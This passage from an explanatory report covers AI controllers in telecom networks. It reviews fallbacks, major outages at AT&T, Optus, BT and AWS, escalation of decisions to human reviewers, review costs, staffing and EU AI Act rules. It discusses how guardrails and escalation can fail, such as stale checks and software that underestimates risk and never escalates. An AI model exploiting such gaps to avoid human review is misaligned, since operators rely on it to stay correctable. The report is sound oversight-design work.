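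If the model returns a plan that breaks a fixed limit, the system rejects it and uses conservative default values. If the digital twin drifts too far from the real network, the controller uses only live measurements, with smaller steps and stricter checks.

He and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation of 12 cells and 20 users, in 50 runs of ten minutes each. They switched off several components one at a time to see what each contributed, but they did not interrupt the language model during a run. The closest evidence comes from a comparison of the network with and without the model's coordination:

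| Slice | Delay that 1% of packets exceed, with model | Without model | Capacity used, with model | Without model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 15.0 ms | 18.0 ms | 61% | 68% |
| Low-delay services | 7.8 ms | 9.5 ms | 50% | 55% |
| Simple connected devices | 30.0 ms | 35.0 ms | 39% | 42% |

Running without the model made service somewhat slower and less efficient, which is a tolerable loss for a fallback. But these figures compare steady operation with and without the model, under light to moderate load. A network that suddenly lost its model would start with a stored plan made for the current traffic. For the first few minutes, that plan might work better than running with no model, but after an hour it might work worse. An operator would need to decide when a stored plan is too old to use.

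In the test without the digital twin, losing the twin did moderate harm on average but much more in rare conditions, such as a sudden crowd. One of the twin's functions is to prepare tested responses to such events in advance, so a controller that loses the twin also loses its best fallbacks.

### Why a network has no harmless "off"

Engineers try to give dangerous machines a safe state, a condition in which they can remain stopped without causing harm. For example, a lift can stop between floors and a factory robot can freeze with its arm in the air, which is inconvenient but hurts nobody.

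Switching off a telephone network prevents people from calling an ambulance. About 5.8 billion people subscribed to mobile services in 2024, according to *6G Resilience* (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), and hospitals, transport and emergency services increasingly rely on the same networks. The paper calls on designers of the next mobile generation to plan for graceful degradation, in which a damaged network keeps its essential functions running, and for islanded operation, in which a part that has lost contact with the rest keeps working on its own.

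Switching off its signal may be a safe state for an individual tower, because phones can often use another company's network for emergency calls. But a phone may not look for another network while it can still detect its own. If a tower keeps transmitting after the systems behind it have failed, nearby phones can stay connected to it even though it can't carry their calls. Australian operators therefore shut down the signals of affected towers during a disruption, a practice called wilting that Utility Magazine's *Post incident review makes final report on nationwide Optus outage* describes.

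A half-working tower can be more dangerous than one that has stopped transmitting. Wilting a tower, which means shutting off its signal, helps only where another network has coverage and enough capacity for the extra calls. In a valley with a single operator, it doesn't help the caller. An operator therefore can't set one safe state for its whole network, and has to know which other networks could carry emergency calls in each area.

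### AT&T: a protective mode that disconnected everyone

In four large outages between 2023 and 2025, protective automation or a backup system made matters worse or created new problems. Conventional software and human mistakes were enough to cause these failures, and the accounts published by regulators, a parliamentary committee and a company do not mention AI. The four cases can't show how often fallbacks fail, because a fallback that works rarely leads to a public investigation.

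At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an employee of the American operator AT&T connected new equipment to its live network. Another employee had configured the equipment incorrectly, and nobody had done the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. Other equipment passed the error further into the network. At 2:45 the network entered "protect mode", an automatic response that cut the towers off from the systems handling voice and 5G data to stop the fault from spreading.

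An outage at AT&T Mobility in February 2024 disconnected every device on its network, according to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) by the FCC, the American telecom regulator. The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 emergency calls. Phones could still reach the emergency number 911 if they found another company's network, but not if they were in SOS mode and attached to an AT&T tower.

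The national outage began three minutes after the faulty change. The invented supervisor at the start of this report needed 7 minutes and 40 seconds to respond, so even a fairly quick team would have been too late.

AT&T took almost two hours to remove the equipment, and restoring full service took at least twelve. When the protective mode ended, all the phones tried to register with the network at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. Some emergency calls were still failing in the afternoon because of this congestion. As an invented example, systems that could register 5,000 phones a second would need almost seven hours to register 125 million, even if every attempt succeeded. When attempts fail, phones try again, which makes the wait longer.

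AT&T did restore the network for emergency workers first, by 5:00, although it did not start telling them about the outage until 5:53.

The FCC accepted that the protective mode was there to contain faults. It criticised AT&T for failing to prepare for what would happen after the mode activated, and for leaving out controls in neighbouring equipment that would have prevented the outage entirely. AT&T searched its network for other equipment without these controls and added them within 48 hours. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) concluded that established industry practices, including peer review, laboratory tests, checks after a change and a written plan for reversing it, would probably have prevented or reduced the outage. All of these practices were about a decade old or older.

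The FCC referred the case to its enforcement staff for possible breaches of its rules. In August 2024, AT&T agreed to pay $950,000 to settle an investigation into a different outage, a year earlier, in which more than 400 emergency calls failed in 74 minutes. A contractor's technician had accidentally disabled part of the network during a test, and AT&T's system did not adjust by itself, according to The Star's *AT&T to pay $950,000 to resolve investigation into 911 outage* (2024).

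### Optus: 90 routers with the same limit

Optus lost its mobile, fixed and internet services across Australia at 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023. A routine upgrade at an internet exchange owned by its parent company, Singtel, had diverted traffic to another link. A large amount of routing information then spread through the Optus network. About 90 routers reached a preset limit on how much they could accept and disconnected themselves for protection.

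Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* records that Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then Optus's chief executive, told senators the Optus team had not known about these failsafe limits and its risk reviews had not considered that all 90 routers might shut themselves down at once. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* quotes Optus as saying the limits were defaults supplied with the equipment. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had performed as configured.

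The 90 routers shared a limit and received the same flood of information, so the same conditions that disconnected one disconnected the rest. They were no more independent than validators that all consult the same inventory. Disconnecting was a reasonable way for each router to protect itself, provided that the others stayed in service.

Rogers lost its network in July 2022 because its core routers accepted a similar flood and crashed. Optus's customers also lost service, even though its routers avoided overload.

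The disconnection also cut engineers off from the network. Technicians had to restart or reconnect routers in person, according to iTnews' *Optus attributes outage to bad router data from peer*. Optus began restarting the network at 10:30 am, more than six hours after the outage began, and had to reboot about 100 devices at 14 sites. It declared the outage over at 4:00 pm.

Emergency calls failed partly because some of Optus's 3G towers stayed on although the network behind them could not carry calls. The 4G and 5G towers had automatically entered a safe state by wilting (ceasing to transmit). Some phones near the 3G towers that stayed on did not look for another network. BTW Media's *Optus and the outage that made emergency calling a carrier accountability test* reports, in its summary of the regulator's findings, that Optus had no remote connection for switching those towers off.

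Optus first said that 229 emergency calls had failed and later raised the figure to at least 2,697. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, counted people instead of calls and found that 2,145 could not reach the emergency service. ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) also reports that Optus failed to make 369 required welfare checks on people who had tried to call. Optus companies paid more than A$12 million, and ACMA concluded that the outage "should have been preventable".

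Emergency calls on Optus failed again during a firewall upgrade in September 2025. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that only 150 of the 605 people who tried to call got through. Manekar and Lahiri (2025), reporting for Reuters, link two deaths to the failure. ACMA (2026) has taken Optus Mobile to court over it.

### BT: a backup that turned a partial fault into a total one

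In the United Kingdom, BT's call handlers connect emergency callers to the police, fire or ambulance service. At 6:24 a.m. on Sunday 25 June 2023, an error in a configuration file began to disrupt the handlers' computers. The computers restarted when a call arrived, logged handlers out and dropped calls during transfer, though many calls still got through.

BT could not find the cause and decided to switch to its disaster recovery platform, a standby system. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) reports that staff made a mistake during the first attempt, at 7:33 am, because the instructions were poorly documented and the team did not know the procedure. The service then went from losing some calls to losing all of them. BT completed the switch at 8:50 am, but the platform struggled with the number of calls, and the disruption lasted until 4:56 pm. Nearly 14,000 call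 attempts by 12,392 people failed.

In Simplex terms, BT's fallback had two faults. Switching took far longer than it should have, and the standby system could not handle demand once it was running. The original error caused neither fault, and BT could have discovered both while the main system was working normally.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined BT £17.5 million for being unprepared for an outage of the 999 emergency call service. The fine was reduced by 30 per cent from £25 million because BT admitted liability and settled. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) says BT lacked an adequate backup system and clearly defined, tested procedures for identifying and dealing with such incidents. The penalty also reflected Ofcom's finding that factors within BT's control had prolonged the outage.

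### AWS: two programs that undid each other's work

AWS is not a telecom operator, but its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 is the closest of the four to a failure of autonomous control. Nobody made a faulty change that night, but two copies of the same program interfered with each other and left the network in a state that the automation could not repair.

The programs maintained entries in DNS, the directory computers use to look up the address of an online service. A planner regularly wrote a new list of addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three copies of an updater, in separate locations, applied the lists independently so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

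Before applying a list, each updater checked once that the list was newer than the one in use. That night, one updater passed this check and then suffered an unusually long delay. Meanwhile, a second updater applied a newer list and started deleting very old ones. The delayed updater, whose check was no longer valid, then applied its old list, and the second updater deleted that list as out of date, which left the directory entry empty. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, and no updater could apply a new list until engineers repaired it by hand.

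The check had worked, but its result was out of date by the time the updater acted on it. A network guardrail can fail in the same way if conditions change between its check and the action, for example because another controller acts in the meantime.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory in 2 hours and 37 minutes. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then collapsed while recovering. It had lost its registration of many servers and tried to renew all of them, but the renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing. The system put the failed renewals back in the queue, which made the queue longer. For example, if a system handles 100 requests a second and each request is valid for 60 seconds, any request behind the first 6,000 will expire before its turn comes, so the system can spend all its time on expired requests.

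AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers escaped it by restricting new work and restarting selected machines.

The automatic protection then caused more problems. A separate program checked the equipment that distributes traffic and removed any that failed. New machines failed the check because their network settings had not yet arrived, even though the underlying equipment was healthy. The program repeatedly removed capacity and restored it after the next successful check. As the checking system became overloaded, it also began to shift traffic away from entire locations. Engineers recovered the lost capacity by turning off this automatic response.

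AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m. Pacific time, 14 and a half hours after it began. Its account gives no figure for emergency calls, but callers to businesses using its call centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence. AWS switched off the planner and updaters worldwide until it could fix them.

### What would have shortened the outages

In three of the four cases, recovery took much longer than the main repair:

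| Outage | From start to main repair | From main repair to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Almost 2 hours, removing the equipment | More than 10 hours |
| Optus | 6 hours 25 minutes, starting the reboot | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| BT | 2 hours 26 minutes, reaching the standby system | 8 hours 6 minutes |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes, restoring the directory | 11 hours 55 minutes |

The stages are only roughly comparable, because BT's switch bypassed its fault while AT&T had removed the cause. Still, they show that an operator that tests only whether a fallback starts misses much of what can go wrong.

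#### Drills

A drill would probably have helped BT most. Staff would have learned the procedure for switching to the standby platform, and testing with a realistic load would have exposed the platform's lack of capacity. Better preparation might have avoided most of the 77 minutes between the failed attempt to switch and the successful one.

Optus had held exercises for smaller failures, such as the loss of Western Australia, but never for the loss of its entire network, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. A paper exercise for a full outage might not have revealed the routers' limits, because a team cannot include a setting it does not know about. It would still have raised the questions of how engineers would reach the routers and who could switch off the 3G towers.

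In March 2024, a technical disruption hampered the centre where Telstra answers Australian emergency calls, and staff turned to a list of backup phone numbers for the emergency services. Several numbers were wrong, so 127 calls were not transferred, as ACMA's *Telstra pays $3 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) reports. Staff could have found the mistakes in a simple drill by ringing each number.

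AT&T could have generated artificial registration requests to find the rate that would overload its systems, without needing 125 million phones in a laboratory. AWS is building a test of this kind for the server system that collapsed. After the 2023 Optus outage, an Australian government review recommended testing the emergency call system from end to end every six months, and the government agreed.

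The same approach would suit an AI controller. An operator could disconnect the language model or the RIC in a test area for several hours, long enough for the stored settings to go out of date, and then reconnect it under load. Bilal and colleagues include recovery and the quality of diagnoses among the things that evaluators should measure in language-model agents.

#### A separate way in

Engineers cannot repair a network remotely if their only connection runs through the part that has failed. In the Optus outage, the clearest example, a separate connection could have let staff restart some routers without travelling and perhaps wilt the 3G towers (stop them broadcasting) within minutes, which would have helped emergency callers while the rest of the network was down. The government review recommended that operators set up remote access to their management tools that works when the core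 network fails.

AWS had a milder version of the problem. Some of its internal tools depended on the failed database, and engineers had to repair them before they could make further progress. The FCC does not identify access problems as a cause of delay in AT&T's case, so a separate connection might have made little difference there.

This connection needs its own power supply and login system, or it may fail together with the network. It also gives attackers another route to the most sensitive equipment, which is a reason to protect it well and use it rarely. But if staff never use it, they may find out during an outage that it does not work, so drills can be used to test it beforehand.

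#### Limits on mass disconnection

AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit makes sense because the number of machines that fail together helps indicate the cause. If one machine in a hundred fails a check, it is probably faulty, but if 80 fail at once, they more likely share a cause or the check itself is wrong. Removing the machines one after another would fix neither problem.

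This would be harder to apply to Optus's 90 routers. To let only ten disconnect at a time, the routers would have to coordinate, possibly while the network between them was failing. A router forced to stay connected might also have crashed, as those at Rogers did. Optus instead reconfigured its gateway routers to keep large routing changes from spreading, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. If the changes are stopped there, no one has to choose which routers may disconnect.

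A cap on AT&T's protective mode could have kept some customers connected, but it might also have let the error spread into other systems. The FCC's findings do not show which would have been worse. A limit on reconnection is easier to defend, because admitting phones in batches, at a rate the registration systems could handle, might have restored service sooner overall, though it would have deliberately delayed some customers. AWS's engineers did much the same when they restricted new work to let the server system recover.

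Both kinds of limit leave a decision for somebody to make. If most of the equipment in a region appears faulty, software can stop removing it after the first tenth, but may not be able to determine whether the rest is healthy. It then has to keep the network as stable as possible and request human help.

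## Automated escalation to people

A request for help is useful only if it reaches someone who can answer it while there is still time to intervene. Most cases should therefore go to slower, better-informed software first. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) sets a target for future networks in which people decide the thresholds for exceptions in advance.

### One case on its way up

Suppose a crowd is leaving a stadium and an xApp tries to move phones from an overloaded cell to its neighbour. A guardrail blocks the move because the neighbour has to keep some capacity free for emergency calls. The xApp tries again in the next 100-millisecond cycle, and the guardrail blocks it again. After 20 blocked attempts in two seconds, the faster RIC passes the case to an rApp on the slower RIC and keeps the last permitted settings in the meantime.

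The rApp detects that a third cell nearby is in sleep mode and sends it a wake command, but the cell does not respond. It may be broken, or the rApp's data may be out of date. The rApp slows video in the crowded cell, a small step the operator approved in advance, and passes the case to the management system, which holds the maintenance schedule. A contractor has switched the third cell off for repairs. The management system has no authority to interrupt that work, so it refers the decision to operations staff, who can call the contractor or accept slow video for half an hour. If nobody responds, video stays slow until the crowd has gone.

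| Handover | What triggers it | What travels with the case | What the network does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RIC to slower RIC | Repeated refusals or late results | Refused proposals, the limits that blocked them, recent measurements | Keeps the last permitted settings |
| Slower RIC to management system | Low confidence, disagreement between validators, effects outside the radio network | The proposed change, its predicted effects, explanations already ruled out | Takes a smaller step or holds |
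| Management system to operations staff | High possible loss, no automatic way to undo the action, an unfamiliar situation | A recommendation, the alternatives, a deadline and what happens when it passes | Holds, apart from emergency measures approved in advance |

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, already uses several of these triggers. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair Azure's data centre networks. The agents call a person when another agent fails to answer in time, when their confidence in a diagnosis is too low, when an incident differs too much from known patterns, or when an action could affect too many devices.

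Rakuten Mobile's proposed system would also escalate when the evidence is too old. Soldani and colleagues point out that even if the digital twin matched the network at the last comparison, the two may have drifted apart since. Changes to antenna tilt and certain handover settings would skip the lighter model and go to the twin or, if there is no validated twin, to a person. These changes take time to show their full effect, and nobody has yet measured how far ahead the lighter model predicts reliably.

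*Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) proposes a similar chain for fibre networks. An inspecting agent reports a fault to an operation agent, which decides whether it can fix the problem itself, for instance by adjusting optical power. A maintenance agent works on faults that need repair and helps the staff who repair them.

The information passed on with an escalated case determines how much work a person has to repeat. Bilal and colleagues want a diagnostic agent to hand over its queries and the hypotheses it discarded, so that an engineer can see, for example, that it has already ruled out a power failure. This could save a lot of time. In *From Automated to Autonomous* (2026), AI agents took 3 minutes to analyse the failure of a core network function that manages phones' access, compared with 30 minutes by hand. A rule-based script took 15 minutes because it worked through irrelevant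 checks before it stopped and waited for a person. A system that escalates only after running every check can leave people unaware of a problem until it is too late to intervene.

Holding the proposed action is the right default when the network is stable without it. Acting on a smaller scale suits changes that the software can divide and reverse, such as new settings for many cells. The network should proceed during a person's review only if delay would do more harm than a mistake and the person could still undo the mistake.

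### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is. If the network proceeds without a review, the expected loss is pL. A review costs c in staff time and w in harm from waiting, and the reviewer catches a wrong action with probability r. The expected loss with a review is therefore

c + w + (1 − r)pL

This is smaller than pL when

r·p·L > c + w

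so the network should escalate whenever that condition holds.

For example, an rApp might propose new handover settings for 200 cells because phones keep switching back and forth between them. Here r is 0.4, rounded from the 39 per cent of hidden faults that programmers fixed in the earlier experiment. All the other figures are invented. The new settings have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, which would cost €20,000 in dropped calls and complaints. Five minutes of an engineer's time costs €5. The existing problem costs €150 an hour, so a 20-minute wait costs €50.

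| Situation | r·p·L | c + w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cells, 20-minute wait | €400 | €55 | Escalate |
| One cell, 20-minute wait | €2 | €5.25 | Proceed |
| 200 cells, three-hour wait | €400 | €455 | Proceed |
| 200 cells, 20-minute wait, software puts p at 0.5% | €40 | €55 | Proceed, wrongly |

The last row is the most worrying because the danger is unchanged, but the software underestimates it tenfold and so never escalates to a person. An operator should check the software's estimates of p against what happened after past actions, including those that no person reviewed.

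With a three-hour queue, the rule favours proceeding without a review, even though p may be higher than usual when a network is in trouble. The rApp could instead change only 20 of the 200 cells at first. This reduces the expected loss without a review from €1,000 to €100, and staff can decide about the other 180 after seeing the result.

The rule ignores that reviewers also reject good actions. If they reject a share f of good actions, each worth G, the right-hand side grows by f(1 − p)G. Rejecting one good action in ten, each worth €1,000, would add €95. The 200-cell change would still be worth reviewing after a 20-minute wait, but many smaller changes would not.

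Money is a poor measure of L when an action could cut off emergency calls. An operator would do better to leave such actions out of the calculation and hold each one until a person decides whether to allow it. But a repair that would restore emergency calls belongs among the measures approved in advance, because delaying it is dangerous.

### How many people the queue needs

The invented network of 10,000 cells makes 36 million decisions an hour. If it escalates one in a million, staff receive 36 cases an hour, and at five minutes each:

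36 × 5 ÷ 60 = 3 people always busy

Three people could not keep up in practice, because cases arrive at irregular intervals and reviewers cannot make up the time they spend idle when the queue is empty. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and varied review times, gives an average wait of about two and a half minutes with four people and 35 seconds with five. Keeping five people on duty around the clock takes at least 24 employees on a 35-hour week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

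Five minutes is also optimistic for a difficult case. TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* reports that in 2023, China Mobile processed 30,000 fault tickets a month in Guangdong province for the links that connect base stations to the core network, and experts spent an average of 45 minutes on each. That workload would keep 31 people busy day and night for one kind of fault in one province. At 45 minutes per case, the invented network would keep 27 people busy at all times instead of three.

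The share of decisions that the software escalates matters even more, and Soldani and colleagues say that nobody has measured it for their design. They split it into the share q that always needs more than the light check and the share s of the remaining actions that fail it:

escalated share = q + s(1 − q)

If both were 1 per cent, almost 2 per cent of actions would be escalated. AT&T's network technology chief, Yigal Elbaz, said that AI already makes about 700,000 changes a day in the company's network, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Network X Americas*. Escalating 2 per cent of those would produce about 580 cases an hour and keep 48 reviewers busy. A digital twin could resolve some of these cases before they reached people. If only one change in a million were escalated, AT&T's staff would see fewer than one case a day.

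### Why cases arrive together

A fault that multiplies escalations by a hundred would send the invented network's staff 3,600 cases an hour, enough work for 300 people. The five on duty can finish 60 an hour, so 3,540 cases would be waiting after the first hour. Even if the fault then ended, the team could handle only 24 old cases an hour on top of its normal load, so the backlog would take about six days to clear.

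Such surges are likely because the cases share causes. One failed power supply can take down several sites and send unfamiliar traffic to the sites around them. Every agent watching those sites may then simultaneously face a situation it doesn't recognize. If the fault also disables the validators, a system that blocks unchecked actions will queue them all for human review.

Protective rules can add to the surge. The Azure system automatically reduces the agents' authority over a category of incident when the failure rate in that category rises. If failures rise across categories, the whole system can fall back to advisory mode, in which agents only make suggestions and people carry them out. This is a sensible response to AI that has started making mistakes, but if the agents had been resolving 90 per cent of incidents alone, staff would have ten times as much work, probably during a serious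 incident.

#### What triage can do

Triage means sorting cases so that staff spend their time where it prevents the most harm. Software can cancel proposals that the fault has made pointless, such as energy-saving requests in an area that has lost service. It can let others expire at their deadline if doing nothing is safe, and combine cases with the same cause. If software combined the 3,600 cases at the same rate as the telecom alarms described earlier, 44 to an incident, about 82 would remain. Seven people could handle those at five minutes each, although a combined case would probably take longer to understand.

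Staff should start with cases where a review prevents a large loss and the time to intervene is about to run out. During a surge, reviewing one case leaves others waiting, so c in the rule reflects the harm from that delay rather than the engineer's pay. This raises c, and minor cases no longer qualify for review.

The Japanese operator KDDI has used AI for part of this work since February 2026. KDDI's *Starting Operation of "Fault Recovery support Agent"* (2026) says the company could already recover quickly from single-system failures, but that failures across several systems took time to diagnose. The agent uses a map of how services and systems depend on one another. When many alarms arrive, it looks for the system whose position on the map best explains them, checks recent maintenance work and presents the likely cause to operations staff. KDDI plans another agent to isolate equipment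 and carry out repairs, but has published no figures on how often the current one is right.

NTT DOCOMO, another Japanese operator, has a similar system that covers more than a million devices, according to the company's *AI Centric Network*. Japan Industry News reports that the system recommends actions to maintenance engineers and has cut the response time for complex failures by more than 50 per cent.

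Grouping cases raises the stakes of each decision. If a person approves one repair for 44 related cases and the software has misidentified the cause, all 44 repairs may be wrong. The combined case therefore needs its own, higher L, and staff should be able to approve the repair at one site before extending it to the others.

### Workflows in service and on test

Rakuten Mobile has published two accounts of AI agents working in its live network. One concerns second-line support, the team that takes over faults the first line could not resolve. Specialised agents collected evidence from the radio network and its software, chose a recovery action and confirmed that it had worked before closing the case. People can review and correct the recorded cause, but this happens after the action, so it cannot prevent a bad repair.

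In the other case, an agent investigated the availability of the voice call system. It could not reach some of the equipment, so it looked for evidence elsewhere and noted in its report what it could not verify. It changed nothing in the network. An engineer reading such a report knows where to look next, whereas a plausible guess in place of the missing evidence could send them to the wrong place.

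Soldani and colleagues give no counts, success rates or timings for either workflow, so the records show that agents can do these jobs in a live network, but not how often they succeed or how much work they leave for people.

#### An rApp that waits for approval

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) presents an rApp that cannot change the network without a person's approval. It collects reports about phones moving between cells and sends them in batches to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. If the pattern is abnormal, the model can request more evidence, such as logs or current settings, or send a person an explanation and a proposed change. It can repeat this loop only a limited number of times, for example five. Separate software applies the change after a person approves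 it.

The researchers tested the rApp on a working network with two indoor cells. They deliberately chose bad handover settings and sent a robot dog with a video camera back and forth across the boundary between the cells. The robot's connection kept jumping from one cell to the other, and its video stuttered. The rApp found that differences in signal strength of less than 1 decibel were triggering the switches. It recommended switching only when the difference was larger and lasted 320 milliseconds instead of 100. A person approved the change, and the video was visibly steadier in the next run.

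The approval step is well placed because the old settings stay in force during the wait, with only some loss of video quality, and a person has time to ask questions. But the test covered only one network fault, one correct diagnosis and one approval, so it can't be used to estimate r. A test of whether the reviewer adds any safety would have to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them reviewers reject.

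Approvers also need to see exactly what the network will receive. In the published conversation, the rApp recommends raising the signal offset setting to 4 decibels, but the update that Ngo and colleagues describe set it to 6, with no unit given. The conversation is simplified and the equipment may use different units, so a reviewer with only those two numbers could not tell whether the network had applied the approved change.

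Large European operators are also keeping people involved in network decisions for now. Deutsche Telekom is extending automation across its network while keeping human approval for critical changes, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange executive Philippe Ensarguet describes a progression from assisting people to recommending actions and then acting within set boundaries, with operators earning trust at each step.

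### How much software repairs alone

Companies have published several figures for the share of network faults that software repairs, or could repair, without people:

| Company | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Failures of rack switches | 99.7% |
| Facebook, 2018 | Failures of fabric switches, which connect the racks | 99.5% |
| Facebook, 2018 | Failures of core devices | 75% |
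| Microsoft Azure, 2026 | Incidents of well-understood kinds | Over 90% |
| Comcast, 2026 | "Network events" that its local computing centres can heal | 77% |
| Some telecom operators | Fault reports they estimate they could resolve | 95% |

The figures for Facebook (now Meta) come from *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) and cover one month in its data centres. High repair rates for simple, uniform equipment therefore predate language-model agents. Core devices had a lower rate because many ran other manufacturers' software, which did not work with Facebook's repair program. Telecom networks also mix equipment from many makers, so the 75 per cent rate for core devices may be the better guide to them.

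Malik's figure excludes unfamiliar failures and is reported without incident counts. Malik also reports that fewer than 5 per cent of the repairs were unnecessary and that no customers were affected by them. Comcast's figure comes from a conference speech and describes what its centres can do. The 95 per cent figure is a TM Forum estimate quoted by Fierce Network.

Other published results do not give a share. Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian agent took more than 100 actions by itself in its first month and identified 237,000 events in 2026. Dividing the first number by the second would not give a meaningful share, because the events appear to be public gatherings, not faults. During the carnival season, the agent monitored 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five that reached peak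 load. Shabeer (2026), in *AI Predictive Maintenance in Telecom 2026*, lists several operators' results but warns that differences in networks, periods and definitions prevent a direct comparison.

In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6 per cent of communications providers said they had a highly autonomous network, although they reported the most progress in resolving tickets and repairing incidents automatically.

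### Keeping staff able to take over

Automation leaves staff with the harder faults and less routine practice, as Bainbridge warned. At Facebook, people had to deal with 0.3% of rack switch failures but 25% of core device failures, and a mistake in a core device can affect far more of the network.

Suppose a team of 20 engineers handles 1,000 incidents a month, 10 of which involve one kind of routing fault. Each engineer sees that fault about once every two months. If software resolves 90 per cent of incidents of every kind, each engineer sees the fault once in 20 months, and some will leave before they have seen it twice.

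Malik presents the change as an improvement because engineers can concentrate on new kinds of failure and on making the system better. The Azure system also records how engineers resolve incidents, extracts the common steps and turns them into written procedures for the agents, so the company keeps some of an experienced engineer's knowledge when that engineer leaves. But reading a procedure doesn't build the same skill as practising it, and engineers most need skill when no procedure fits. The method also depends on engineers still resolving incidents for the system to observe. Malik does not report measuring whether the engineers' own skills held up.

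Engineers were more involved in handling faults during China Mobile's early rollout in Hangzhou. In 2023, more than 100 maintenance engineers there used an automated system daily and closed over 8,000 fault tickets a month, or roughly 80 each. This gave them plenty of practice, although it may have been practice in following the software's suggestions. China Mobile has since cut operational labour by the equivalent of 5,500 people a year, about a tenth of the workforce in the areas concerned, so fewer engineers now get that experience.

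An operator could return some routine faults to its staff. If the team of 20 took back 5 per cent of the 900 incidents that software now resolves, at 45 minutes each, the work would take about 34 hours a month, or less than two hours per engineer. The engineers should reach their own diagnosis before they see the software's, and then find out which was right. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants fixed a larger share of hidden faults after they learned how they had done. Comparing the diagnoses would also show the operator whether the software's confidence is justified.

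Cases returned to staff for training must leave them plenty of time to intervene, because customers should not lose service for the sake of training. Sudden failures of emergency calls don't leave enough time, so staff can practise handling them safely only in drills.

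## Which laws apply to AI that runs networks

In the European Union, the AI Act requires human oversight of an AI system only if the system is high-risk. Use in critical infrastructure is only part of the test for that class, though engineering papers on autonomous networks often assume it is enough to make telecom AI high-risk. Most of the AI that now allocates capacity or saves energy probably falls outside the class, and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Older laws on security, outages and emergency calls already bind operators, whatever kind of software made the decision.

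### The route to high-risk status

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission reads the list. As the law firm behind McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out, a system is high-risk under this entry only if it meets three conditions:

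1. The system is intended for use as a safety component.
2. Its intended use concerns the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure.
3. A government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on essential services.

Public telecom networks are on the directive's list of digital infrastructure, so the second condition is usually easy to meet. The third depends on whether a government has designated the operator as a critical entity. The same rApp could be high-risk at a large designated operator and outside the class at a small undesignated one, even if the small one provides the only coverage in a remote area. Annex III does not mention designation, so this condition is the Commission's interpretation and a court could reject it. An operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers that it is a critical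 entity and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its tender documents.

The software must also be an AI system, which under the Act means that it infers from its input how to produce an output. A fixed rule such as "never put the hospital's cell to sleep" does not qualify. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on this definition also exclude some machine learning that only speeds up established optimisation methods, for example to allocate bandwidth on telecom satellites. Some capacity controllers on the ground may fall outside the Act for the same reason.

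The provider, normally the company that develops the system, classifies it, and national authorities supervise the classification. The classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot advertise an AI agent for every kind of network task and then avoid the high-risk class with one line in its terms of service.

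The provider's duties can also pass to the operator. Suppose an operator buys an rApp sold for saving energy and uses it to protect emergency coverage. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the operator legally becomes its provider.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, having a person approve each decision does not by itself take a system out of the class, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow supporting task. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a network does more than a supporting task.

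AI built into regulated products, which include radio equipment, can become high-risk by a separate route if the product needs an outside assessment. This route will seldom apply to AI in a base station. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, an outside assessment does not count if its only purpose is to address risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health and safety.

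### Dates and systems already in use

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A provider that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the law, but a company designing a high-risk network controller today has very few of them to follow.

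It would also be judging its own work. For the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

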